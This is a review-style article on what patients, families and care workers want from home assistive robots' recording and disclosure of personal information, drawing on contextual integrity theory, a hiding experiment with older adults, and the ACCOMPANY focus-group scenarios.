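# What patients and caregivers need from the memory and discretion of home assistive robots

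## Home assistive robots, the people around them and the information they handle

A home assistive robot helps an ill, disabled or older person in a private home with daily tasks, health routines or company. Some talk and give reminders. Others carry things between rooms, let a nurse look in remotely, or help a person eat. They must sense the home and the people in it to do this work, and many store that information or send it over the internet. A household that uses one therefore has to decide what the robot may record, how long it may keep that information and who may receive it.

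### A missed pill

Suppose an eighty-year-old woman takes a tablet for high blood pressure every morning at eight. She lives with her husband, a nurse visits twice a week, and a daughter in another city phones most evenings. One morning the robot in the kitchen reminds her at eight, and she says she will take the tablet in a minute. At half past eight it is still in its tray.

Recording is the capture of sound, images, sensor readings or notes about a person. Here the microphone picks up her answer, and a camera or a switch in the tray registers that the tablet has not moved. Retention covers what is kept afterwards, in what form and for how long. This might be a video clip or a timestamped line of text, kept for a day or for ten years. Disclosure is passing the information to another person or organisation, for example through an alert to the nurse or a spoken remark that a guest overhears.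 A robot can record information without retaining it, or retain it without disclosing it, so a family could object to one of these steps and accept the rest.

Machine ethics researchers call a similar case the Medication Dilemma. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated it in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*. A resident acknowledges a reminder, but the robot detects that the medicine is still there. It must then choose whether to alert an off-site care worker immediately, log the miss and reset the timer, or remind the resident again. Ramanayake and Nallur scored each response for the resident's wellbeing and autonomy. An immediate report counted against autonomy as heavily as disobeying the resident, while logging counted in favour of autonomy, on the assumption that the resident meant to skip the dose. But a care worker in the simulation reads the log several times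 a week, so logging also discloses the missed dose, only later, and deciding what the robot retains partly determines what it will disclose.

Missed doses matter more for some medicines than for others, so in the simulation expected harm grows with the medicine's importance and with the number of doses missed in a row. Missing blood-pressure tablets can be serious. *Understanding Barriers and Design Opportunities to Improve Healthcare and QOL* (2021) quotes an older man who forgot his tablets one night, found a very high reading the next day and had his family take him to the emergency room. Devices to help with missed doses are now in trials, including an AI-assisted home medication device for people with cognitive impairment, described in UC Davis Health's *Clinical trial tests AI-assisted medication device for older adults with memory loss* (2026).

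### Kinds of robot and what they sense

Companion robots help mainly through conversation, reminders and encouragement. One example is ElliQ, a tabletop device. The University of Texas Medical Branch is recruiting older adults for a study of ElliQ's reminders and wellness check-ins (UTMB, 2026). A companion robot needs a microphone and usually a camera, and it has to store some information about the person's schedule and habits.

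A mobile helper moves through the home to fetch, carry or prompt, like the robot that rolls into a New Hampshire couple's living room in AP's *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026). It needs a map of the rooms and a way to measure distance, often a depth camera or a laser scanner. The map can be fairly simple. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) describes maps that mark only places such as "bed area", with no pictures of them.

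Remotely operated robots carry a live camera and microphone so that a clinician or relative elsewhere can steer them and talk to the person at home. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019) concerns this type of robot. The operator sees the room in real time, even if the robot stores nothing.

Physically assistive robots, such as robotic arms and exoskeletons, help people eat, wash or move. They need force and touch sensors, and sometimes signals from the user's body. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), people with paralysed limbs used a wearable device that reads the electrical activity of muscles to steer a mobile robot at home. The paper notes that few manipulation robots have been placed in homes for repeated use, so most of what researchers know about privacy comes from robots that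 talk to people or watch them.

The types overlap. A companion may sit on wheels, and fixed sensors around the house may feed information to any of them.

Sensors often pick up much more than their task requires. *Privacy at Home* (Schulz, Herstad and Holone, 2018) examines each piece of equipment on a plausible home robot. The robot's ultra-wideband radio sensor could detect breathing or heart rate from several metres away, and through walls. Its microphone might upload speech to another computer for processing. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that people were unaware of what a robot could sense. For example, they did not know that it could see behind itself. For the missed pill, a switch in the tray would show whether anyone had opened it. A camera would also show this, but it would record the nightdress, the husband and the letter from the bank as well.

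### Sensing, inferring and speaking

The switch on the pill box detects only that the lid stayed shut. "She has not taken her tablet" is an inference, since she may have taken one from another box. "She is becoming forgetful" is a larger inference that needs weeks of readings and a guess about their cause. When the robot speaks, asking "Have you had your tablet?" reveals less to a guest in the room than announcing a missed dose, though both are based on the same reading.

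The robot's record can also be wrong or disputed. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) used filmed scenes in which a home healthcare robot tells someone at four o'clock that their medicine is due, but the person remembers it being due at five. If the robot had sent a "missed dose" message directly to a daughter, she would have received only the robot's side of the disagreement, stated as fact.

### The people around the robot

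The care recipient is the patient, disabled person or older adult whom the robot helps. Informal caregivers are relatives, friends or neighbours who give care without pay, and formal caregivers are nurses, home aides and other paid workers. Other residents live with the sensors but do not receive care, and visitors may not know the sensors are there. A company supplies the robot's software and often holds the data.

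Someone other than the care recipient often sets up the robot. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that in private homes families tend to do this, and that they sometimes favour more monitoring than the older person wants. Clinicians may ask for detailed data when the person would rather set strict limits. Caregivers also have an interest in being left alone. One participant in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) hoped that a robot might coax a person with dementia back to bed without waking the caregiver.

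In the example of the untouched tablet in the kitchen, the nurse wants to know whether a high reading comes from the wrong dose or a missed one. The daughter wants reassurance. The husband may want to know about the missed tablet, or may be tired of being the one who nags. The woman may have skipped it on purpose because it makes her dizzy, and may prefer to raise that with her doctor in her own time.

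The company's interests are the hardest for a household to see. Sedenberg, Chuang and Mulligan (2016), in *Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices*, imagine a boy who uses a learning robot for three years. A larger firm later buys the manufacturer, and when he is thirty his childhood speech records help it to sell products for his baby. The story is invented, but it rests on a plain observation: data can outlast both the condition that justified collecting them and the firm that made the promise. (A robot that a family buys for itself also falls largely outside American health-privacy law.)

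*Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 248 publications and found privacy listed as a possible benefit as well as a hazard, because a human helper necessarily intrudes on private life and a robot has no personal interest in what it sees. Some people might well prefer a robot's help in the bathroom to a stranger's. This argument is much stronger for a robot that sends nothing out of the house, since people elsewhere may see whatever it sends.

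### Informational, physical and decisional privacy

*A Taxonomy of Privacy Constructs for Privacy-Sensitive Robotics* (2017) divides privacy into informational, physical, psychological and social kinds, while Sedenberg and colleagues replace the social kind with a decisional one. Three of these kinds matter most for a robot in the home.

Informational privacy concerns what others learn about a person. It is wider than secrecy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* entry gives the example of medical data, which are private although many people in a health system know them. Physical privacy concerns the body and the space around it. Decisional privacy is the freedom to make one's own choices without interference, which includes the right to refuse, pause or mute a robot.

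A robot can violate one of these kinds of privacy without violating the others. If it follows the woman into the bathroom to repeat its reminder, it invades her physical privacy even with every camera off. It interferes with her decisional privacy if it reminds her nine times until she gives in, even though no information has left the house. Processing all data on the device is a common engineering remedy, but it doesn't help with either problem.

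Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, discusses ROB-IN, a Spanish project to build a home robot that can pass health information to staff or family. Liedo argues that such robots should never act paternalistically, that is, override a person's choice for that person's own good. In Liedo's view, users are adults and should be presumed competent. Whether paternalism is acceptable also depends on the relationship. A parent may forbid a child sweets but a stranger may not, and a robot cannot take the parent's place. Liedo adds that relatives and health staff can still handle the hard conflicts.

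That last reason requires giving up some informational privacy, because relatives and nurses can take over a problem only if someone tells them about it. The argument also applies only to competent users; in Liedo's view, a person who loses that capacity is no longer a suitable user of this type of robot. Researchers have not kept to that limit. Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues (2026), in *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare*, reviewed 39 studies in real homes, 13 of which included people with some cognitive impairment.

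### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, is the most widely used tool for distinguishing acceptable disclosures from unacceptable ones. Nissenbaum (2019) explains in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that privacy is preserved when personal information flows according to the legitimate norms of its social context, such as healthcare, friendship or work. Sharing information is therefore not in itself a loss of privacy. For example, a patient loses no privacy by describing symptoms to a doctor.

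A full description of an information flow includes five things: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition of transfer, such as consent, confidentiality, legal compulsion or sale. Nissenbaum calls this condition the transmission principle. The table lists these five things for the missed pill, then changes one at a time.

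| Parameter | Starting case | New recipient only | New condition only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The robot | The robot | The robot |
| Recipient | The visiting nurse | A neighbour | The visiting nurse |
| Subject | The woman | The woman | The woman |
| Type of information | A missed dose of blood-pressure medicine | A missed dose of blood-pressure medicine | A missed dose of blood-pressure medicine |
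| Condition of transfer | In confidence | In confidence | The nurse's employer may sell it on |

The starting case fits ordinary expectations of nursing, but telling the neighbour does not, even if the neighbour is discreet. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018) gives a similar example with medical records, which a person might share with a doctor in confidence but withhold from a boss. In the last column, the flow is wrong because of what may happen next, even though the right person receives the right fact. The parameters also interact, so telling the neighbour might be proper if the condition were the woman's own consent. Consent can also come from someone else, such as a legal guardian, which is called proxy consent.

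The daughter is a harder case than the neighbour. In *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider say that an information flow can conform to existing norms, breach one, or be covered by none, which they call a lacuna. Families have customs about what a nurse may tell a daughter, but few about what a robot may tell her when it is present at every breakfast and can report every evening. A breach or a lacuna calls for further judgement about who gains and loses, which moral and political values are at stake, and what purpose the context serves. On that last point, Nissenbaum observes that patients who fear where their information will go may lie to their doctors or stay away. Similarly, a woman who finds out that the robot reports each missed tablet to her daughter may start dropping tablets down the sink, which would make the nurse's record unreliable.

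The theory is somewhat hard to apply to homes and sensors. Nissenbaum says that in healthcare one can usually assume the subject is the patient without specifying it each time. That shortcut fails in a kitchen, because the microphone also picks up the husband and the neighbour. Inference is a deeper difficulty. The theory's norms apply to meaningful types of information, such as a diagnosis, and a raw signal from a lid switch has no such meaning. Nissenbaum concedes that such data fall outside the norms entirely, although months of lid readings could support a guess about dementia. Use is not among the theory's five parameters, but Nissenbaum reports being increasingly persuaded that it should be. It matters for a home robot because a company might receive a record of a missed dose in order to send an alert and then use it to train a product.

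### How researchers find out what people want

Interviews are good for finding worries that nobody thought to ask about. In *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 Americans about a home social robot that the researchers had invented by combining features of five products on sale. The participants, who believed the robot was real, worried about what it might infer about them and expected health-privacy law to cover its medical uses. But most were unfamiliar with such robots, and their average age was 46, so they had to imagine being old when they discussed elderly users. The sample was also too small to show how common any worry is.

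Surveys can describe the views of the people they sample, but respondents answer brief questions, often about a machine they have never lived with. A vignette study resembles a survey but is more controlled, because people judge short written situations whose details the researchers vary systematically. Contextual integrity suits this method, since a researcher can replace a nurse with a neighbour, keep everything else the same and compare the judgements. The 2018 smart-home study generated its situations this way and included information flows with no condition attached. Nissenbaum cites earlier vignette research in which people filled in the missing detail differently when a description left out a parameter. Vignettes measure what people judge acceptable in a written situation, which may differ from what they tolerate at home.

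Home deployments come closest to real use. The 39 that Karaosmanoglu and colleagues reviewed had between 1 and 220 participants and lasted from two days to four years. Privacy concerns were reported as a barrier in 7 of them, and poor robot performance in 23. These figures count the studies that reported each problem, not the people who had it, so they don't measure how much privacy matters relative to performance. People who strongly object to a robot in the house are also unlikely to volunteer for a trial, and a short trial may end before the robot has learned anything its user would want to hide.

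## What people do when a camera or a robot is watching

People do not always act on the privacy worries they describe to researchers. *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors in a Home Monitored* (Caine, Šabanović and Carter, 2012) describes a study of actual behaviour, in which the researchers gave 18 older adults something to hide and left them alone with a monitoring device. Most of the people who hid anything had an ordinary wall camera in the room. The researchers had expected the most hiding around a robot that followed people about, because its body and movement would keep reminding them that someone was watching.

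### The surprise party experiment

The participants were between 69 and 88 years old, 81 on average, and came from a retirement community. All were white, and more than half reported incomes above $75,000. All lived independently, so they were people who may need care in the future but did not yet depend on help. The sessions took place in a five-room house that Indiana University uses for robot research.

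Caine and colleagues randomly assigned six people to each of three devices. The first was a camera mounted near the ceiling in a corner. The second was a low, stationary robot, about 40 centimetres across, with a webcam on top. The third was the same robot, but a research assistant steered it remotely so that it followed the participant around.

Each person named someone who could become their caregiver and imagined that this caregiver was monitoring them through the device. They then had to prepare a surprise birthday party for the caregiver. Their tasks included phoning a guest, blowing up a balloon, hanging a "Happy Birthday" banner, taking in a flower delivery, icing a cupcake and putting on a birthday T-shirt. The researchers left them alone for up to 30 minutes and watched remotely by camera. The party was an ethical way to create a secret, since nobody had to undress or discuss an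 illness. But spoiling a surprise does little harm, and people might guard a medical secret much more carefully.

The main measure was how many people showed "privacy enhancing behaviours", meaning anything a person does to avoid or reduce a privacy concern. Some participants covered the lens with tape or a painting, or turned the robot's camera away. Others moved the party to another room, walked backwards, held the flowers behind their back or folded their arms over the writing on the T-shirt. Three people, all in the camera group, guarded what they said on the phone. One avoided mentioning when the party was or what it was for.

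Participants also rated how comfortable they were with various household activities, first in general and then imagining the device in their own home. The table gives the main results by device.

| | Wall camera | Stationary robot | Mobile robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who showed privacy enhancing behaviours | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Average loss of comfort with sex with a partner | 5.0 points | 4.67 points | 0.5 points |
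| Average loss of comfort with drinking alcohol | 0 points | 0.67 points | −1.67 points (a gain) |

Caine and colleagues pooled the two robot groups and compared the 4 of 6 people in the camera group who hid something with the 2 of 12 in the robot groups who did. They call the difference significant at p = .057, which is above the usual threshold of .05. They also used a one-tailed test, which counts only chance results in the direction they observed, although they had predicted the opposite direction. Counting both directions gives about .11, meaning that if the device made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in nine. If one of the four people in the camera group had hidden nothing, even the one-tailed figure would have been about .18.

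So the experiment is weak evidence that cameras make people more guarded than robots do. It's better evidence that monitoring changes what some older people do at home, because six of the 18 participants tried to hide something about a birthday party. Two of them did so twelve times each, and one of those two was the only person in the mobile robot group who hid anything.

### What people least want a device to see

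Across all 18 people, average comfort fell most for sex with a partner, by 3.4 points. It fell by 1.9 points for physical contact with a partner, 1.3 for taking a shower, 0.7 for paying bills, and 0.3 each for having friends over and blowing one's nose. This suggests that bedrooms and bathrooms should be the first rooms kept free of cameras, although cameras elsewhere may also capture sensitive activities, such as paying bills at the kitchen table.

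Comfort rose slightly for six activities, including exercising, dancing around the house, having an argument and watching a film. Caine and colleagues suggest that these are risky for an older person, who might be glad if someone could see a fall. That explanation fits dancing better than it fits watching a film. The gains were also small compared with the differences between people. The largest gain, for arguing, averaged 0.72 points with a standard deviation of 2.2, which could easily be chance in a group of 18.

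People's comfort with being monitored depends on the type of sensor and its purpose, as well as the activity. *User Perception of Smart Home Surveillance Among Adults Aged 50 Years and Older*, a 2024 review, found that people accepted motion and environmental sensors most readily, generally saw door, window and fall sensors as unthreatening, and regarded cameras and smart speakers as invasive. Schulz and colleagues describe earlier interviews about a home robot in which nobody was entirely comfortable with the robot recording information, but people tolerated it when the reason was obvious.

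### Why the robots met with less hiding

Caine and colleagues first suspected that unfamiliarity was the cause. Most people know what a camera does and may have habits for dealing with one, but a robot is new to them, even with a webcam in plain view on top. The researchers judged that the interviews did not support this explanation, because participants had reasonable ideas about all three devices. One compared the stationary robot to Skype, and another called it a remote television and speaker system.

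This is less convincing for the mobile robot. The answers the paper quotes about it concern its movement, saying that it was drawn to motion and seemed to follow people around. Someone can notice this without thinking about a person watching from another building. The interviewer also asked only after the party was ready, and the question may have prompted a thought the participant had not had earlier.

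The position of the camera is a simpler explanation. The wall camera looked down on the room from near the ceiling, while the robots sat close to the floor. One person in the mobile group said that the robot "wasn't at the right place" to monitor anything. If others thought the same, the experiment partly compared a good view with a poor one, and people might have hidden just as much from a taller robot. This explanation fits the stationary robot well, but it fits the one that kept following people less well.

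Several people in the robot groups gave another reason, which was that they assumed their caregiver could not be watching at that moment. One supposed that the caregiver would already be on her way over. Caine and colleagues planned to explore this explanation further. It would explain the difference between devices only if people think of a wall camera as always on and a robot as something a caregiver looks through now and then. One person in the camera group hinted at this in an interview, saying that the camera could see "instantly like a TV, 24/7".

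Ratings of comfort with having sex with a partner fell by about five points when the camera or the stationary robot was present, but hardly at all with the mobile robot. Caine and colleagues suggest that people thought they could send the mobile robot out of the bedroom, or that whoever was steering it would be considerate enough to leave. But the paper describes no command for sending the robot away, and a research assistant was driving it. If this explanation is right, people felt comfortable because they assumed they had control over the robot that they did not have.

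### Comfort or misunderstanding

A person who behaves normally in front of a robot may be comfortable with it, may have forgotten about it, or may not realise what it can sense. All three look the same on video. One participant said that the mobile robot never bothered them and that it was "as if it wasn't there", which could describe comfort or inattention. Inattention also occurred with the camera: two people in that group who did not hide anything said that it had not occurred to them to do so or that they were just following directions.

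People may also be more likely to forget about sensors the longer they live with them. In studies covered by the 2024 review, some or most participants eventually forgot that there were sensors in their homes. A half-hour session in a laboratory house is too short to show this effect. A robot that has been in someone's home for a year may see their most private behaviour because they no longer think about the robot.

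Misunderstanding is harder to detect, because people who misunderstand a robot can still give sensible reasons for what they do. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux (2021), in *Do Privacy Concerns About Social Robots Affect Use Intentions?*, describe earlier interviews about Snackbot, a robot that delivered snacks in an office. Most interviewees did not understand what kinds of data it collected. They also did not distinguish what its sensors picked up from what it inferred from those data. Snackbot's users were not patients, so the finding does not show how common this confusion is among people receiving care.

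Some remarks from other studies suggest that the difference between seeing and knowing matters in homes too. One of Caine's participants thought the caregiver might see the work going on but would not "catch on" to what it was for. This participant was relying on the caregiver not to infer the purpose, which was risky with a human viewer and is riskier with software that can read the words on a banner.

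In *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities*, a 2025 interview study, seven participants had no privacy concerns, even after the researchers had explained the robot's cameras and remote operators. One participant had not thought about privacy because they would never tell such a machine anything too sensitive to be exposed. But the robot used cameras to find its way around, so it could pick up a good deal that nobody had told it. The seven participants' answers are better evidence of a lack of concern than silence would be, but at least one may have rested on a wrong idea of how a robot learns things.

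A manufacturer or a family can't treat relaxed behaviour around a robot as permission to record, because a person who doesn't know that the robot is recording would probably be relaxed too. Some people may have thought about it and decided that they don't mind, and none of this evidence proves that people are secretly uncomfortable around robots.

### Which older adults worry more

In *I still need my privacy*, Reinhardt, Khurana and Hernández Acosta (2021) asked 1,090 German-speaking older adults about their comfort and privacy preferences for mobile assistant robots. Women tended to express more concern than men, and people without a robot more than robot owners.

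The mix of men and women probably does not explain why people in the party experiment hid less from the robots. Five of the six people in Caine's mobile robot group were women, compared with three of six in each of the other groups. If the German pattern held there, and if concern leads to hiding, the mobile group should have been the most guarded, but only one of its members hid anything.

The difference between owners and non-owners has at least three possible causes. Owners may have learned from experience that their robot is harmless, they may have stopped noticing it, or the people with the strongest objections may never have bought one. A single survey cannot separate these causes. Also, the robot an older person owned in 2021 was probably a vacuum cleaner, and owning one does little to prepare someone for a robot that listens to conversations.

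People who worry about privacy also do not necessarily refuse to use a robot. In an earlier survey, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux found no significant link between people's privacy concerns about robots in general and their willingness to use one. They then described a fictional robot in versions that had the same functions but were more or less invasive, and people were more willing to use the privacy-friendly version. Perhaps a general worry has little effect until someone has a concrete alternative to choose. The University of Göttingen's *PRIBONY*, a project on older adults and home robots that began in 2024, is based on the concern that such worries can change how people behave at home or lead them to reject the robot.

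### Recording indicators and off switches

People can't decide what to do in front of a robot if they can't tell when it is recording. The participants with physical disabilities, including those who had no privacy concerns, liked the idea of a light or sound to announce that a remote operator had connected. Two others disliked someone being able to look into their home without notice, and suggested making this illegal and keeping a log of remote access that they could check. With a log, they could also find out about connections made when no one was there to see a light, or while they were asleep.

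The party experiment suggests that one light may not be enough, because several participants knew that the robot had a camera but assumed that nobody was looking through it. To correct this, a robot would have to show separately that it is sensing, that it is storing what it senses, and that a person is watching live. Users would still not learn from these signals what the robot has inferred.

The form of the signal also matters. A study led by Windl (2024) collected 86 ways for a domestic robot to communicate what its cameras, microphones and internet connection are doing, and found that familiar, physical cues such as camera shutters increased trust. People can check for themselves that a shutter is closed. Schulz and colleagues point out that when someone asks a robot to turn off its camera and it replies that it has, the person has to trust the reply. Microphones are a problem because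 they are hard to find and cover.

Explaining how a robot uses people's information seems to achieve little unless they can also control that use. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2025) reports an online study of 200 people about a coaching robot that handles sensitive information. The study varied how much the robot explained about its use of the information, whether users could control that use, and whether the robot shared things without being asked. Control had the strongest effect on how appropriate people found the sharing, while explanations alone did not make it seem more appropriate. When users had control, they did not mind the robot acting on its own initiative. Participants judged sharing in a coaching scenario, not recording at home, but the results suggest that a light showing when a robot is recording would satisfy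 few people without a switch to stop it. In *Rules for Robots* (Xi and Oehlberg, 2026), the six older adults who worked with the researchers on privacy designs also wanted to operate a robot's privacy controls themselves.

An off switch is risky for someone who may fall. Schulz and colleagues ask what happens if a person needs the robot while its sensors are off and cannot turn it back on. They propose a "snooze", after which the sensors restart by themselves. This gives the person a period of privacy and limits the wait for help after a fall. How long the snooze should last depends on the person, but even ten minutes is a long time to lie on the floor.

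People can also get privacy from a robot by walking away from it, as they do with other people. Someone who cannot walk easily needs to be able to send the robot out of the room instead. But leaving the room gives no protection against a radio sensor that works through walls. Schulz and colleagues suggest that a robot might use such a sensor only when it cannot otherwise find the person, and signal clearly when it does. In a bathroom, a thermal camera could detect a fall without showing facial details. For navigation, a laser scanner just above the floor can find obstacles without identifying anyone.

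Schulz and colleagues ask whether the system should record a deliberate switch-off of the sensors separately from a restart or a fault. A daughter who sees "sensors off, 9 to 10 p.m." every Friday learns something about her mother's Friday evenings, even though the robot recorded nothing else. If the daughter can turn the sensors back on from her phone, her mother does not really control them.

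## What a robot should report to nurses and family

ACCOMPANY, a European project to develop a robotic companion for older people, asked 123 older people, informal caregivers and formal caregivers to discuss cases in which people disagree about how to use such a robot. The prevailing view in every type of group was that the robot should call for help if the user fell and could not get up, even if the user had forbidden it. Participants disagreed more about everyday health information. Older people raised few objections to a nurse seeing it, but had mixed feelings about their families seeing it.

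### The 21 focus groups

The project ran from October 2011 to September 2014 and cost about €4.8 million, according to the European Commission's CORDIS page, *Acceptable robotiCs COMPanions for AgeiNg Years*. Its engineers adapted the Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm, to work in a home fitted with sensors. They designed it for an older person living alone who was cognitively able but whose physical health and memory were starting to decline. The groups therefore did not discuss robots for people with dementia.

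Heather Draper and Tom Sorell led the project's work on ethics. Their paper *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (2016) describes nine groups of older people (55 participants, aged 62 to 95), six of informal caregivers (30) and six of formal caregivers (38), in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Only four informal and six formal caregivers took part in the UK, too few to compare countries.

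Most participants came from panels that the project had set up to evaluate its robot, and most had already encountered the robot in person. Those in Birmingham watched a video of it instead. People who join such a panel are probably more interested in robots than most people, which may help explain why the older participants accepted the idea of a robot at home more readily than the caregivers expected older people to.

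Facilitators led the discussions in the local language, using the same scenarios and questions everywhere. The researchers translated one representative French and one representative Dutch transcript for each type of group. Draper and Sorell analysed these and the six British transcripts in English, 12 in all, and the local facilitators coded the other nine. The coders looked for six values that Draper and Sorell had proposed beforehand (autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness) and for any themes that did not fit them. They discussed their coding until they agreed, but Jenkins and Draper (2015) acknowledge in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* that the coders did not formally measure how often they had agreed at the start.

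Draper and Sorell did not count how many people held each view, so the study is better evidence of people's reasons than of how common those reasons are. They also wrote the scenarios to bring the six values into conflict, and say that this almost certainly biased the results.

### Marie and her nurse

Marie is 78, was widowed ten years ago and lives alone. A nurse comes once a week to change the dressings on her leg ulcers. Moving around would help the ulcers heal, so several times a day her robot suggests walking to the window together to look at the garden or the street. Marie ignores these suggestions because walking is uncomfortable and she is afraid of falling. The nurse would like her to go to the kitchen with the robot and let it carry her drink back, but Marie sends it alone to fetch bottles of water.

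Marie is grateful when the robot reminds her to take her antibiotics. Its reminders to put her leg up irritate her, since she hardly ever forgets and likes to get comfortable first. Sometimes she puts the leg down so that her cat can sit on her lap. The ulcers are slow to heal. When the nurse asks whether she is moving around more, Marie always says she is.

Draper and Sorell describe Marie's scenario as one in which visiting health workers can look at what the robot has stored about her exercise. However, the scenario's text doesn't mention a record, and participants had no clear idea what the robot would record or in what format. Showing a nurse a daily count of walks to the window is very different from showing them a day of video.

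One older participant in a Hertfordshire group favoured the robot informing the nurse, since otherwise there was "no point having the robot doing these things". *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, by Draper, Sorell and colleagues, quotes a member of a Birmingham group who felt comfortable with a robot recording Marie's movements and reporting them to somebody who would use their discretion. Another member found this "very Big Brother-ish", and said it amounted to telling her that "we're going to catch you out if you try and lie". The two may have disagreed less about the recording than about what the nurse would do with it.

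The caregivers suggested several uses for the record. A Dutch informal caregiver said the robot could note how often Marie got out of her chair, "just like we do". A French formal caregiver wanted the nurse to check the information automatically every day. A Dutch one liked that patients could not alter a measurement before it reached the doctor: "They cannot cheat, right?" A British one suggested that Marie and the nurse could "look at the print out together", which would be less invasive than having the robot announce that she had not got up when told.

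Draper and Sorell approve of Marie and her nurse looking at the printout together, if Marie consents, because it could show what is stopping her from walking. They reject using the record to check whether she is telling the truth. They think older people should control who sees their robot's data, so Marie should be as free to mislead her nurse as a patient without a robot. They consider the objection that this means colluding in a patient's dishonesty, but still conclude that the nurse needs Marie's consent.

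This protects Marie more than some of the older participants asked for, although those who don't mind a nurse looking could agree to it. It also has a medical drawback, because a nurse who believes that Marie is walking and sees that her ulcers are not healing may look for the wrong cause.

Draper and Sorell are much less worried about the recording itself. They compare a robot that announces every dose of medicine, like an alarm clock, with one that monitors the tablets and speaks only after a missed dose. The monitoring robot stores more information but gives the person a chance to remember unaided. They argue that the person loses no privacy if nobody else can see the information.

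They would still let a robot raise an alarm once missed medication became dangerous. That exception is hard to apply to Marie's walking, because her leg may get slightly worse each week without ever reaching a point that calls for an alarm.

### Louis and his daughters-in-law

Louis is 75 and determined to stay in his own home, in a small town where two of his sons live. His daughters-in-law regularly bring him food, help him clean and do his laundry. An accident in his forties left one leg somewhat weak, and he finds it increasingly hard to get out of his chair and walk with his sticks. His robot supports him when he stands, and he can call it if he falls. He also uses its screen to play poker online and to send blood pressure readings to his doctor, who sometimes adjusts his medicine based on them.

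Louis falls about once a week and can usually get up with the robot's help. Recently, though, he lay in the cold for several hours, unable to reach the toilet, and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law took turns sitting with him during the day until he recovered. While doing so, they found out about the poker, at which he often loses money.

They have taken away Louis's sticks so that he has to use a walking frame, and they want to block the poker site and have the robot alert them as soon as he falls. Louis says that what he does with his money is up to him. He doesn't want them rushing round after every fall, because he can usually get himself up.

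Most participants wanted to give Louis time to get up before the robot called anyone. One Dutch formal caregiver suggested an alarm after ten minutes in the same spot. Participants would let Louis choose whom the robot called, not necessarily his daughters-in-law, and, within narrow limits, how long it waited. They would not let him tell it to call nobody. They did not agree on the longest acceptable wait and were vague about when he would come to harm.

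Many of them could not accept that a robot might be in the room and do nothing, since no human caregiver would behave like that. They had also just read about the hours on the floor and the infection. More of them might have sided with Louis if he had always managed to get up in the scenario.

Participants treated his blood pressure differently from his falls. An older Dutch participant thought it was enough for the doctor to see the readings and asked, "Why again telling the daughters-in-law?" An older participant in Hertfordshire said that the daughters-in-law "should be entitled to know things that deal with his safety", but that his personal life was his own business while he was of sound mind.

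The table combines the findings on falls with the summary of views on health information in *Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People* (Draper, Sorell and colleagues, 2014).

| | Older people | Informal caregivers | Formal caregivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse or doctor sees health information | Few objections, but some unease about constant monitoring | Saw the value, and the importance of privacy | Saw the value, and the importance of privacy |
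| Family sees health information | Mixed feelings | Saw the value of having access | Tended to oppose it |
| Robot calls for help after a serious fall, against the person's wishes | Mostly in favour | Mostly in favour | Mostly in favour |

Jenkins and Draper were surprised that older people were the most willing to have the robot monitor health and report to professionals, since their own privacy was at stake. The formal caregivers opposed sharing information with families. Their training probably contributed to this, because they tended to discuss privacy in terms of their professional codes.

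### What relatives and care workers have at stake

Louis's refusal affects the people who look after him. An older participant in Birmingham said the daughters-in-law had invested a lot in his care, and that there was "a bit of a quid pro quo". A French informal caregiver thought an alert would spare the family unnecessary journeys. A British formal caregiver imagined telling Louis that "we don't have any peace of mind" and that nobody could go on supporting him at home without the alert. Louis would then have to choose between keeping his falls private and keeping the help that allows him to live at home.

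Relatives may have other reasons for wanting information. Two formal caregivers, one French and one Dutch, suspected that the family might want to stop Louis's poker to protect their inheritance. Older participants were sometimes more sympathetic to the family. One in France said "the children are the ones who have to pick up the pieces afterwards", and one in Britain feared that a large debt could become a family problem and make Louis lose his house.

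Participants generally thought that informal caregivers' interests counted when those interests concerned the care they gave, but that a threatened inheritance did not entitle caregivers to interfere with how Louis lived. The same test could apply to what a robot reports. Louis's daughters-in-law need to know about a serious fall to help him, whereas a list of his poker sessions would mainly help them control his spending.

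Some participants in all three types of group also disagreed with the scenario's family about who should be in charge. They said Louis's sons should deal with him, although the daughters-in-law do the visiting. Some thought blood relatives had a better claim. Others gave practical reasons, for example that a son could lift Louis more easily, or would feel less awkward helping him after a fall in the shower. A robot with a single setting for "family" could not account for these distinctions, and an alert sent only to the sons might not reach the person most likely to come.

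Withholding a robot's reports from relatives also has risks. Jenkins and Draper point out that a robot may collect information that an informal caregiver used to gather. If the robot passes this only to professionals, the caregiver may feel less important than the machine, resent it and do less. They suggest using the robot only where informal caregivers say they need help. The worry is plausible, but the focus groups could not test it because nobody in them had lived with the robot.

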